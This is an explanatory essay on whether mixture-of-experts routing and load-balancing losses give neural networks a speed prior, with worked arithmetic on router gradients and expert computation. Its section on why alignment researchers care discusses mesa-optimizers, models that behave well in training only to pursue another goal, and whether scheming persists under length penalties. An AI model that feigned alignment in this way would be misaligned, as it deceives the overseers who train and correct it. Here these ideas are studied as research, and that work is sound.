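# Mixture-of-experts routing, activation sparsity and whether they make neural networks favour cheap computation

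## What a speed prior is and why sparse networks might have one

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that runs only a few of its parts on each piece of input. Many large language models have this design because it lets a network store far more than it uses on any one word. Ordinary networks develop a similar sparsity without anyone planning it. After training, most of their internal units are at or near zero on any given input. If a network can get by on a fraction of its computation, training might come to favour solutions that need less of it. Researchers call such a preference a speed prior. It would matter because the solution that needs less computation is often different from the general one. For example, looking up a stored answer takes fewer steps than working it out.

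### How a transformer computes and learns

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The feed-forward block works on each vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and multiplies by a second table to restore the original size. The numbers between the two multiplications are the block's neurons. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every possible next token.

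Engineers measure the work of running a network in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each of the network's weights, also called parameters, takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a block takes about two FLOPs per parameter per token. A feed-forward block with vectors of 4,096 numbers and four times as many neurons has about 134 million parameters and takes about 268 million FLOPs for every token, however difficult the token is. The figure also stays the same whatever values the weights have, since standard hardware takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Attention needs more computation as the text gets longer, but the increase doesn't depend on how difficult the text is. Arora, Eyuboglu and Rudra (2024), in *Efficient language models as arithmetic circuits*, give this growth with length as the reason transformers cannot take in a whole genome.

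A dense network runs all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts network replaces the single feed-forward block with several parallel blocks, called experts. A small learned function, the router, picks a few experts for each token.

Training starts from random parameters. The training program measures the network's error on a batch of text (the loss), calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this many thousands of times is called gradient descent. Gradient descent can therefore act only on properties of the network that affect the loss, directly or indirectly.

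The training data alone do not determine which network training produces. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) illustrates this with an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. The number of input-output rules that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and practically every one of those rules is useless on sums outside the training set, yet the trained network generalised. Networks can also represent the bad rules. Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded failure on held-out data, and found classifiers with near-perfect training accuracy that scored under 53 per cent on a test where guessing scores 50. In parameter space, these classifiers lay close to the ones that ordinary training finds, which scored 98.5 per cent. Training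 therefore favours some of the solutions that fit the data over others. This tendency is its inductive bias, and a speed prior may be part of it.

### Schmidhuber's prior and its looser descendants

The idea is older than the networks. It comes from the theory of prediction, where one asks how plausible a string of bits x is before seeing any evidence. Ray Solomonoff's answer was to feed a universal computer with coin flips and ask how likely it is to print something that begins with x. Any particular program p, |p| bits long, turns up with probability 2^(−|p|), so the prior is a sum over all the programs that print x:

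M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

Short programs dominate the sum. How long they run makes no difference, and partly for that reason no computer can calculate M.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed to count time as well. The starting point in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, from 2000, is a postulate: the total prior probability of all strings that cannot be computed within time t should be inversely proportional to t. To turn this into a formula Schmidhuber used a procedure named FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program of length up to i gets 2^(i−|p|) instructions, so every phase takes about twice as long as the one before, and it counts for half as much:

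S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) Σ 2^(−|p|)

The inner sum runs over the programs that print x in phase i. Schmidhuber devoted *The Speed Prior* (2002) to this distribution. In *The New AI* (2003), he explained that it is based on the fastest way of describing an object, whereas Solomonoff's older measure is based on the shortest.

The formula hides how the trade works. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that, up to a constant factor, it equals

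S(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

where t(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to print x. Doubling the runtime halves a program's weight, and one more bit of length quarters it. Schmidhuber's coin-tossing version of the prior makes it plain where both factors come from. The machine must win a coin toss each time it wants to double its time allowance, and each new bit of program costs one toss to choose the bit and also halves the allowance.

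Suppose two programs print the same string. One is 20 bits long and takes 2^40 steps, about a trillion, while the other is 30 bits long and takes 2^10, about a thousand. Solomonoff's prior gives the shorter program 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. The Speed Prior gives the shorter program a weight of 2^(−80) and the longer one 2^(−70), so the longer program has 1,024 times the weight. Length still matters under the Speed Prior, since if the faster program had been 36 bits long, it would have had less weight than the 20-bit one under both priors.

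Schmidhuber proposed the Speed Prior partly to make predictions about a universe that is itself the output of a computation, and not for any purpose related to AI safety. Alignment researchers, who study how to get AI systems to pursue the ends people intend, adopted the name and use it more broadly. Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, uses it for a class of priors. Some penalise the number of steps a Turing machine takes in combination with the length of its program. Others penalise the size of a logic circuit (how many gates it has) or its depth (the longest chain of gates from input to output). The capitalised name still refers to Schmidhuber's distribution, while a lower-case speed prior is any preference, among solutions that fit the data, for those that take less computation to run.

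The looser usage can mislead because Schmidhuber's formula always penalises program length heavily, while some of its descendants do not. Hubinger points out that a strong enough penalty on runtime alone produces a lookup table that memorises everything. Counting steps does not define a proper probability distribution without something like a length term, but circuit size needs no such addition because the number of gates is already a kind of description length.

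### Why alignment researchers care

The link to safety depends on the difference between searching for an answer and having one stored. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training will produce a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. The worry is that its internal objective may match the developers' objective during training but differ from it later.

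Their example is a network that has to solve one long maze. It can store every turn, which takes a long description but almost no computation, or it can contain a general path-finding procedure, which has a short description and works on any maze but runs slowly. Pressure for short descriptions therefore favours search, even when training only shows the one maze. A penalty on runtime instead favours heuristics, which are narrow rules or stored answers that work on a limited class of inputs, because training can do the search in advance and leave only the results in the network.

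The same paper has a toy model of when search pays. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and training has P bits of optimisation power to spend. To build a network that can do x bits of search when it runs, training must spend f(x) of them, and it spreads whatever is left across all N situations. The optimisation that bears on any one situation is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x

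As N grows, the first term shrinks and search at runtime becomes the better option. This model puts no penalty on runtime computation. Suppose instead that each bit of search carries a penalty c when the network runs (the paper does not take this step). The last term becomes (1 − c)x, so the world must be more varied before search is worth building, and at c = 1 it never is. A penalty on computation therefore counteracts the effect of a varied training set, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

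Hubinger and colleagues offer the runtime argument as a hypothesis, and the early evidence for it consisted entirely of thought experiments. One of the better ones is in Hubinger's *Musings*. A model must learn how spheres bounce around inside a box, from data in which most spheres only meet their near neighbours. The compact solution is a single rule for a collision between any two spheres, while the fast solution checks only neighbours. The fast solution does well throughout training but fails as soon as the spheres start to mix. Here the speed prior favours a heuristic over the general rule, which is a drawback for anyone who wants capable models. Hubinger replies that a training set with enough mixing would force the model to learn the general rule anyway.

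The other reason for interest in speed priors is that they might discourage deception. A model that behaves well in training only as a means to another goal has to work out that behaving well serves that goal, while a model that simply does the task skips this step. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* expresses the hope that a sharp speed prior might "squeeze out" the additional thinking. How much computation the extra step takes, and how much of it a model could avoid by remembering its conclusion, is a separate question.

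A theoretical argument counts against both hopes. Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, considers a set of tasks so varied that the fastest way to handle them all is to learn a solution to each one on the spot. Each added task increases the computation a lookup table needs, while a learning procedure needs about the same amount each time. The minimal circuit for such a set would therefore contain a search over solutions, and the quickest search tends to return whichever solution is easiest to find, which is not guaranteed to be fast or honest. A reader objected under the post that a truly fastest program would have the good solutions written into it directly. Neither side has measurements to support its position. But the argument shows that "speed favours heuristics" holds only up to some level of variety in the tasks, and language models train on very varied data.

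### The objection from fixed runtime

All of this assumes that training can distinguish fast solutions from slow ones. Belrose denied this in the discussion that followed the essay on counting arguments. Solomonoff's prior, speed priors and circuit priors all rank programs or circuits that differ in size and runtime. Deep learning instead searches over the parameters of one arithmetic circuit, whose structure, size and runtime the developer fixed before training.

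This is correct for a dense network processing a token. The feed-forward block performs the 268 million FLOPs calculated above whether its weights encode a table of memorised facts or one stage of a search. If a penalty on computation were added to the loss, it would be the same for every setting of the parameters, so its gradient would be zero and training would not change.

Hubinger replied that one can easily restrict the theory to algorithms of a fixed size, and Belrose asked to see it done. Even if it can be done, the restriction seems to help the case for a simplicity prior rather than a speed prior, because algorithms of equal size and runtime may still differ in simplicity. Some writers think Solomonoff's theory does describe deep learning, at least roughly, but their accounts also support a preference for simplicity more than one for speed. *Deep learning as program synthesis* treats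 training as a search for simple algorithms composed of reusable pieces, and *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* sketches a derivation in which the network roughly approximates a universal computer with limited compute. If they are right, program length matters to networks, but runtime enters the second account only as a limit.

However, the objection assumes a dense network, where the developer fixes the runtime per token, and some networks work differently. Conditional computation means running only some parts of a network, chosen according to the input. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router's choice depends on learned parameters, so which circuit runs is not fixed in advance. Some designs also let the amount of computation vary, by giving the router an expert that does nothing or by repeating a block of layers more often for some tokens than for others. Even in a dense layer,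 if most neurons output zero, suitable software could skip them, so two settings of the same weights would take different amounts of computation. In each of these cases, "fast" and "slow" might again describe different solutions that gradient descent can reach.

### Three conditions for a speed prior

Whether they do depends on details, and it helps to say exactly what a speed prior would require. Write C(θ, x) for the computation that a network with parameters θ spends on input x. For training to favour cheap solutions, three things must hold:

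1. Runtime must differ between inputs or between solutions, so that C is not a constant.
2. The learned parameters must control the difference: changing θ must be able to change C.
3. Training must reward the cheaper option.

A model can meet some of these conditions without meeting the rest. Attention takes more computation on a long text than on a short one, but no parameter setting shortens the text that a user sends, so control is missing. A reasoning model, which writes out a long train of thought before it answers, does have control, because its parameters determine when it stops writing. This is a second gap in the fixed-runtime objection, which holds for each token but not for the whole answer. The developer chooses whether to also reward such a model for brevity by deducting points for length.

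Meeting all three conditions does not establish how strong a speed prior is, since a penalty on computation can be real and still too small to change what a network learns. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) gives 75 per cent odds that a model which began training with a habit of scheming in its written reasoning would keep the habit under a mild length penalty, because current training leaves so much slack. This is a forecast, not an experimental result.

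The reward condition is the one that people most often assume without checking, and the usual cause is a confusion between a compute budget and a compute penalty. A budget is a fixed amount of computation that every solution may use and that earns nothing if left unused. A penalty is a charge in the training objective that rises with the computation used. With L for the ordinary loss, B for the budget and λ for the price of computation, the two problems are:

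- budget: minimise L(θ) while C stays at or below B
- penalty: minimise L(θ) + λC, with λ greater than zero

Hubinger and colleagues write of an "implicit penalty on time complexity" that arises because a network has to finish computing by the time it produces its output. By the definitions above, this penalty is a budget. If a network has room for 100 sequential steps, training cannot find a procedure that needs 200, but the limit does not favour a procedure that needs 10 steps over one that needs 90.

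A tight budget can still have some of the same effect as a penalty. If a network has more to learn than its neurons can hold, doing one job with less computation leaves room for another, which lowers the loss. Training then favours using less computation on each job, but only because this lowers the loss. The network's total computation does not fall, because the freed capacity goes to other jobs.

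## How top-k routing fixes the computation each token gets

In the most common mixture-of-experts design, top-k routing gives every token a fixed computation budget. The developer chooses k, the number of experts that each token uses, and *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) notes that k then stays the same throughout training and use. The router learns to choose which experts a token gets but can't change how many, so its choices don't get around the fixed-runtime objection.

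### One layer, step by step

Let x be a token's vector as it reaches a layer with N experts. The layer does the following, in the notation of Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, slightly simplified:

1. The router holds one vector of weights rᵢ for each expert and multiplies it with the token's vector, which gives a score sᵢ = rᵢ · x.
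2. The layer picks the k experts with the highest scores. Call this set T.
3. It turns their scores into positive weights that add up to 1: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where the sum runs over the experts in T. All other experts have weight zero.
4. Each expert in T, which is an ordinary feed-forward block, computes its output Eᵢ(x).
5. The layer adds up the weighted outputs: y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x).

The transformer then adds y to x and passes the sum on. Engineers call the path that carries x around the block a residual connection.

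If a layer has four experts and k = 2, a token with scores of 0.3, 2.0, −1.0 and 1.0 goes to experts 2 and 4, which have the highest scores. The exponentials of those two scores are 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 2 outputs (3, −1) and expert 4 outputs (1, 2), the layer's output is 0.73 × (3, −1) + 0.27 × (1, 2) = (2.46, −0.19). Experts 1 and 3 have a weight of zero, so the software doesn't run them.

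### From blending experts to skipping them

In the earliest mixture-of-experts model, every expert ran on every input. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained small groups of very simple networks to tell four vowels apart in recordings of 75 speakers. A gating network, an early form of the router, gave each expert a share of responsibility for each recording. If the experts' outputs were blended, each expert would have to correct the errors left by all the others, and many experts would work on every case. To make the experts compete instead, Jacobs and colleagues scored each one on its own answer. An expert's share of responsibility for a case rose if it did better than the weighted average and fell if it did worse.

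In every simulation with four or eight experts, all but two or three ended with a share of practically zero. Jacobs and colleagues remarked that the system "tends to use as few experts as it can". This saved no computation, because the other experts still ran during training and the error measure did not penalise running them, so the tendency was not a speed prior. Those experts lost their share because the remaining ones were more accurate. The researchers mentioned adding penalty terms to favour solutions with a single active expert, but thought it simpler to redefine the error.

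In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) used a layer that sets every score outside the top k to minus infinity before it computes the weights. Those experts then get weights of exactly zero, so the layer can skip them. The layer also adds random noise to the scores, which helps to spread tokens over the experts. With this method they built layers of up to thousands of experts.

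A footnote in the same paper is directly relevant to speed priors. In earlier work on conditional computation, Bengio and colleagues (2015) used a term in the loss to control how much of the network ran on each example. Shazeer and colleagues left that term out because the fixed budget of k experts per token already enforces the sparsity.

### What a token costs

With d for the length of the token's vector and m for the number of parameters in one expert, the layer's work on a token is roughly

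FLOPs ≈ 2Nd + 2km

The first term is the router's scoring and the second is the experts' work. N appears only in the first term, which is small. As in a dense block, the total does not depend on what the weights have learned.

Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active on any token (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*, 2025). Sixty of its 61 layers are mixture-of-experts layers. Each of these has one shared expert, which runs on every token, and 384 routed experts, of which a token uses eight. The routing sparsity is therefore 1 − 8/384, or about 98 per cent.

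Token vectors in K2 have 7,168 numbers and each expert has 2,048 neurons. An expert contains the two tables of weights in the basic block described earlier, plus a third that controls how strongly each neuron responds. Each expert therefore has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048, or about 44 million, parameters and uses 88 million FLOPs per token. The nine experts that run in a layer use 793 million FLOPs in total. Scoring all 384 routed experts takes another 5.5 million, less than one per cent of that total.

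Active parameters follow the same arithmetic. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, gives the approximation

active ≈ dense part + (k/N) × routed experts + shared experts

The routed experts' parameters grow in proportion to N, so N cancels out of the middle term. In K2 that term is about 21.1 billion parameters. The shared experts add 2.6 billion, and attention and the remaining parts add about 8.8 billion. If Moonshot had doubled the number of experts, the model would have stored about twice as many parameters but done almost the same computation on each token. K2's successor has 2.8 trillion parameters and runs 16 of 896 experts, according to the model card for *Kimi K3*, so its computation per token is larger but still fixed.

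Experiments have relied on this fixed computation per token from the start. Shazeer and colleagues compared models with between 4 and 4,096 experts. Each expert had about a million parameters, and four were active at a time, so every model needed about 8 million multiplications and additions per word. The largest had 24 per cent lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than models that used the same computation but had no idle experts.

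Processing time varies more between tokens than FLOPs do. A large model's experts are spread across many chips, and a token whose experts are far apart or in heavy demand may take longer to process. But the prediction loss does not include processing time, so the delay does not affect what the network learns through that loss. Developers use a separate load-balancing loss to reduce uneven demand.

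### Why a fixed k is a budget

Suppose a top-2 network could process some kind of token in two equally accurate ways, one that needs only a single expert's output, with the other expert adding nothing, and one that needs both. Top-2 training gives no advantage to either, because the layer runs two experts in both cases.

Now suppose that the network could decline its second expert, and that the training objective charged λ for each expert it ran. Solution A would cost λ and solution B would cost 2λ, so training would favour A. If B also lowered the prediction loss by δ, the totals would be

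- A: L + λ
- B: L − δ + 2λ

A has the lower total only when δ is less than λ. With L = 2 and a charge of 0.01 per expert, the comparison comes out like this:

| Advantage of B in prediction loss (δ) | Favoured under top-2 | Total for A with the charge | Total for B with the charge | Favoured with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | neither | 2.010 | 2.020 | A |
| 0.004 | B | 2.010 | 2.016 | A |
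| 0.030 | B | 2.010 | 1.990 | B |

A fixed computation budget and a penalty on computation favour different solutions when the one that uses more computation is only slightly better. Top-2 routing runs two experts for every token regardless, so training favours using the second expert for any improvement, however small. If anything, then, a fixed k encourages a network to use all the computation it is allowed.

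The penalty also works only if the network can use fewer experts. If k stayed at 2, every setting of the parameters would incur the same penalty of 2λ, so the penalty would have no effect, just as in a dense network. To turn top-k routing into a speed prior, a developer would have to let the number of experts vary and penalise the use of each one.

One variant comes close to the first of these changes. The exponential formula never gives a selected expert a weight of exactly zero, but some alternatives do, and *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) calls such an expert a "filler". Software could skip fillers, and the router's parameters would then control how runtime differs between tokens. Even then, the prediction loss would depend on the router only through the final weights, so saving computation would not in itself lower the loss.

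The fixed computation per token rules out some solutions. A K2 layer can use only nine experts on any one token, or 18,432 of its 788,480 expert neurons. The selected experts run in parallel, so none can use another's output until the next layer. k therefore limits how much a layer can do at once, while the number of layers limits how many steps can run in sequence.

A large store of facts suits this limit because it can be spread over all 384 experts while each token needs only a few entries. A procedure that compares many candidates at once has to fit the comparison into nine experts or spread it over several layers. Top-k routing might therefore favour heuristics over some kinds of search, because the search doesn't fit within the limit. Among the solutions that fit, those that need less computation have no advantage.

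### Which gradients reach the router

The way the router learns might still penalise computation, so its gradients need checking. Each expert is either selected or not, and unless two scores are nearly tied, a small change in one of them leaves the same experts selected. The selection itself therefore contributes no gradient, and the router learns from the prediction loss only through the weights gᵢ.

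*Router Drift Control* (2026) derives the gradient. Let v be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and let aᵢ = v · Eᵢ(x), which measures how much expert i's output pushes the loss up. For a selected expert,

∂L/∂sᵢ = gᵢ(aᵢ − ā)

where ā is the weighted average of a over the selected experts. For an unselected expert the gradient is zero. An expert's score therefore rises if its output helps more than the average of the selected group and falls if it helps less. This is very close to the rule by which experts gained and lost responsibility in 1991.

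In the example with four experts, suppose the loss falls by 1 for each unit increase in the output's first number and does not depend on the second. Then a is −3 for expert 2 and −1 for expert 4, and the average is −2.46. The gradient is −0.39 for expert 2's score and +0.39 for expert 4's. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises expert 2's score and lowers expert 4's.

These two gradients cancel because the formula always sums to zero over the selected experts. The prediction loss can therefore shift weight from one selected expert to another, but it cannot push the token towards less expert computation overall. Multiplying the gradient for an expert's score by the token's vector, x, gives the gradient for the router's parameters. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) writes this as x times a single number, which combines the loss gradient, the expert's output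 and the slope of the weighting formula, but not the amount of computation the expert uses.

Other versions of the router have different gradients, but none in common use penalises computation. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) computes the weights over all N experts before selecting any, so the two selected experts in the example would have weights of 0.62 and 0.23, which don't add up to 1. This change made it possible to train with k = 1, where normalising over only the selected expert would always give it a weight of 1, whatever its score. Shazeer and colleagues had conjectured that a router needs at least two experts to learn. With the Switch formula, unselected experts' scores do receive gradients and the selected expert's weight can shrink, but an expert with a weight of 0.1 still takes as many FLOPs as one with a weight of 0.9.

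*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes another method, which ignores the selection of experts when calculating gradients. Every expert's routing weight then gets a gradient based on what that expert would have contributed. This gives the router better information about which experts would be useful, but still none about how much computation they use.

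The rest of the training objective doesn't supply the missing charge either. Nakamura and colleagues write out the form that recent mixture-of-experts language models widely use:

L = prediction loss + α × load-balancing loss + β × router z-loss

The z-loss discourages very large scores, which cause numerical trouble. The load-balancing loss discourages the router from overusing some experts. In the paper's experiments, α is 0.01 and β is 0.001. Neither loss depends on how many experts a token uses, since that number never changes.

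Ordinary top-k routing therefore meets none of the three conditions for a speed prior. Apart from attention, every token takes the same amount of computation. The learned parameters determine which experts process a token but not how much computation it takes, and the loss does not reward using less.

### When an expert is full

Some implementations depart slightly from this picture. To make efficient use of the hardware, they reserve a fixed number of places at each expert before they know where the tokens will go. Fedus and colleagues, who use one expert per token, set the number as

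capacity = (tokens in the batch / N) × capacity factor

With 1,024 tokens, eight experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has 160 places. If the router sends 200 tokens to the same expert, the layer drops 40 of them. No expert processes the dropped tokens, and the residual connection carries their vectors forward unchanged. Fedus and colleagues typically saw fewer than 1 per cent of tokens dropped, but this required good load balancing. Google Research's *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* puts the spare capacity needed to avoid drops at two to eight times the calculated amount.

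Dropping makes computation differ between tokens. The router's parameters partly control this difference, but whether a token is dropped also depends on which other tokens are in the batch. The loss doesn't reward the computation avoided by dropping a token, and it goes up if the experts would have improved the prediction. Dropping doesn't reduce the hardware's work either. An expert assigned only 90 tokens still processes 160 places, 70 of them empty, so the layer performs 8 × 160 = 1,280 expert runs however the tokens are distributed. Implementations without a capacity limit, such as the one Nakamura and colleagues used, give every token its full k experts, so they don't have even this variation.

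### Letting the experts choose

In expert-choice routing, experts select tokens rather than the reverse. Each expert has a fixed number of places and fills them with the tokens that score highest for it. If the batch has n tokens and the developer wants each to get c experts on average, each of the N experts takes nc/N tokens. Google Research argues for this method on the grounds that tokens differ in importance and difficulty and should not all receive the same number of experts.

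With eight tokens, four experts and c = 2, each expert takes four tokens, so there are 16 places to fill whatever the router has learned. One token might get all four experts, several might get two, and another might get none.

Runtime now differs between tokens, and the learned scores control which tokens get more. The total for the batch is still fixed, because no setting of the parameters can make the layer do less work. There is also no reward for needing less work. If 10 places were enough to predict all eight tokens perfectly, the experts would still fill the other six.

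Expert choice does make tokens in the same batch compete for a limited number of places, so the effect of a tight budget described earlier now acts between tokens. This could favour a method that uses little computation for a common, easy kind of token, but only as long as some other token has a use for the places it frees.

Expert choice has had little influence on widely used language models. An expert that picks the best tokens in a batch compares each token with later ones from the same text, but a model generating text one token at a time doesn't have the later ones yet. Li says this is why expert choice did not displace top-k routing in such models.

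## What load-balancing losses charge for

The load-balancing loss penalizes uneven use of the experts. It can't reduce the number of experts a token uses, because top-k routing fixes that number.

### Why routers collapse

At the start of training, all the experts are random and about equally useless. If one happens to suit slightly more tokens than the rest, it gets more training, because an expert learns only from the tokens it processes. It then improves faster and attracts still more tokens. In this process, called expert collapse, the other experts fall behind, and any that receive no tokens stop learning.

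Shazeer and colleagues described the imbalance as "self-reinforcing" and measured its effect in a model with 256 experts, four of them active per token. Without any balancing, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load, and the model's perplexity was 39.8. With balancing losses, the busiest expert had 1.14 times the average load, and perplexity fell to 35.6. A balanced model with only 32 experts had a perplexity of 39.7, so the imbalance had removed the benefit of the other 224 experts.

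Collapse saves no computation, though it looks a little like a speed prior. The network still runs four experts for each token, but it no longer uses most of its stored parameters. The concentration on a few experts in the 1991 experiments saved no computation either.

The other reason for balancing is that when experts are spread across chips, a layer can't finish until the busiest chip has processed all its tokens. If a layer sends each of 1,000 tokens to one of four experts, each on its own chip, an even split gives every chip 250 tokens and they finish together. If one expert gets 700 tokens and the others get 100 each, the chips still perform 1,000 expert runs in total, but the layer takes 2.8 times as long and three chips spend most of that time waiting.

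### The Switch loss in numbers

The usual remedy is the loss that Fedus and colleagues used in the Switch Transformer:

loss = αN Σ fᵢPᵢ

- N is the number of experts in the layer.
- fᵢ is the share of the batch's tokens that the router sends to expert i.
- Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i, over all the tokens in the batch.
- α sets the strength of the loss. Fedus and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01.

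The formula needs both shares and probabilities because fᵢ, like the selection it counts, has no gradient, while Pᵢ does.

For four experts under top-1 routing, with use and probability equal to each other, the loss comes out like this:

| Use and probability of the four experts | Σ fᵢPᵢ | Loss | Expert runs per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | α | 1,000 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.52 | 2.08α | 1,000 |
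| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4α | 1,000 |

The loss quadruples from the first row to the last, while the number of FLOPs stays the same. The loss depends only on how the router divides a constant total, so it cannot train the network to reduce that total.

The gradient confirms this. Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, derive it for the score sᵢ that one token gives to expert i. In the notation used here, with T tokens in the batch and pᵢ for the token's own probabilities, it is

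∂loss/∂sᵢ = (αN/T) pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

where f̄ is the average of f weighted by those probabilities. In the second row of the table, a token with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has f̄ = 0.52. Leaving out the common factor αN/T, the gradient is 0.126 for the busy expert and −0.042 for each of the others. The four numbers add up to zero, as the prediction loss's gradients did in the previous section. Gradient descent therefore lowers the busy expert's score and raises the others, without pushing the token towards less computation.

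The loss rewards speed only in the sense of shorter waiting times. The time a batch takes depends on the busiest chip, the router's parameters control how busy that chip is, and the loss falls as the load evens out. If the three conditions for a speed prior were about waiting time, balanced routing would roughly meet them. But the router shortens the wait by sending tokens to a different expert, where they take just as many FLOPs, so the loss doesn't favour solutions that need less computation. The formula also leaves out the size of an expert, so in a layer with large and small experts, it would push the router to use both equally often.

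### The router z-loss

Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) introduced the router z-loss in *ST-MoE*. For a single token it is

(log Σ exp(sⱼ))²

with the sum over all N experts, and training uses the average over tokens. The four scores in the previous section's example, 0.3, 2.0, −1.0 and 1.0, give a z-loss of 6.1. Adding 10 to every score raises it to 155.5, although the router still picks the same experts with the same weights. The increase has nothing to do with how evenly the router uses the experts or how much they compute.

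Large scores cause numerical trouble because training handles many numbers in a 16-bit format, whose rounding errors grow with the size of the number. If one expert scores 128.5 and ten others score 128, the format rounds 128.5 down to 128, which cuts the leading expert's probability from 14 to 9 per cent. Zoph and colleagues found that four of six training runs were stable without the z-loss and three of three were stable with it, and that predictions were slightly better with it. These are small samples. An alternative that limited the size of each training update also stabilised all three of its runs, but it made predictions far worse.

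### Balancing without a loss term

The Switch loss acts on the same router parameters as the prediction loss, and the two can conflict. A small α leaves the load uneven, while a large one makes predictions worse. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, avoid the conflict by taking balancing out of the loss. Their method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek later used in its V3 model, gives each expert an adjustable bias bᵢ that starts at zero:

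1. The router selects the k experts with the highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ.
2. It weights their outputs by the scores sᵢ alone, so the bias affects only the selection.
3. After each batch, the training program counts the tokens cᵢ that each expert received and updates the bias: bᵢ ← bᵢ + u × sign(c̄ − cᵢ).

Here c̄ is the average count and u is a small step, 0.001 in the main experiments. After each batch, the bias falls by u for every overloaded expert and rises by u for every underloaded one. If one expert gets 700 tokens and three get 100 each, the busy expert's bias falls by 0.002 relative to the others. A token that preferred that expert by 0.1 will switch after about 50 such batches.

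Wang and colleagues measured imbalance by how far the busiest expert's load exceeds an equal share, as a fraction of that share. In a model with a billion parameters, replacing the balancing loss with the bias reduced the excess from 0.72 to 0.04 and perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50. Results were similar in a model with three billion parameters.

This method adds nothing to the loss, so it can't add a penalty for computation. The bias still works somewhat like a price for a place at a popular expert. Hou and Yurtsever cite an analysis by Han and Zhong that identifies the bias with the dual variable of the load constraint, which in optimisation theory is the price of a scarce resource. Lowering all the biases by the same amount would leave every selection unchanged, so the biases can steer tokens between experts but can't discourage the use of experts in general.

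A fixed step has a practical weakness, because it is too small for a severe imbalance and too large near balance. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ID Balancing*, scale the correction to the error. With nᵢ for an expert's token count and n̄ for the average, the error is eᵢ = (n̄ − nᵢ)/n̄, and the update is

bᵢ ← bᵢ + Kᵢₙₜ eᵢ + K_der gᵢ Δeᵢ

Δeᵢ is the change in the error since the last batch, and gᵢ is 1 if the imbalance is getting worse and 0 otherwise. The program then subtracts the average bias from each expert's bias. The name comes from control engineering, where the two corrections are called integral and derivative terms. Both constants are 0.006 in the main experiments. Suppose an expert's load rises from 2.5 to 2.8 times the average. Its error goes from −1.5 to −1.8, and its bias falls by 0.0108 for the size of the error plus 0.0018 because the imbalance is getting worse. DeepSeek's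 rule would lower it by 0.001.

Jin and colleagues compared four methods in a model that routes each token to three of the 768 experts in each layer. Quantile Balancing, the method used in Kimi K3, recalculates each bias from scratch using the scores in the current batch. The table gives overload and shortfall as fractions of an equal share.

| Method | Prediction loss | Worst overload of any expert | Average shortfall of the least-used expert |
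|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss | 1.7527 | 70.76 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek's bias | 1.7426 | 211.19 | 0.74 |
| Quantile Balancing | 1.7432 | 31.11 | 0.64 |
| ID Balancing | 1.7426 | 15.33 | 0.55 |

An overload of 211 means that, at the worst moment, a single expert received about 83 per cent of the tokens in its layer. ID Balancing kept the worst case below 7 per cent. All four models used 0.87 billion of their 18.9 billion parameters on each token, so the differences in balance did not change the amount of computation per token.

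It made little difference to prediction either. The three bias methods' prediction losses were within 0.0023 of one another in every routing setting tested. In a larger model with 69.9 billion parameters, ID Balancing averaged 58.66 over nine benchmarks, against 58.45 for DeepSeek's bias and 58.12 for the balancing loss. Most of the improvement in balance seems to come from scaling the correction. Without the derivative term, the worst overload in the same three-expert setting was 14.96, marginally lower than with it. Hou and Yurtsever argue on theoretical grounds for omitting the derivative term, because it reacts to random differences between batches. LongCat-Flash, a model that can vary its amount of computation, uses a similar bias rule to regulate the average.

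### How widely to balance

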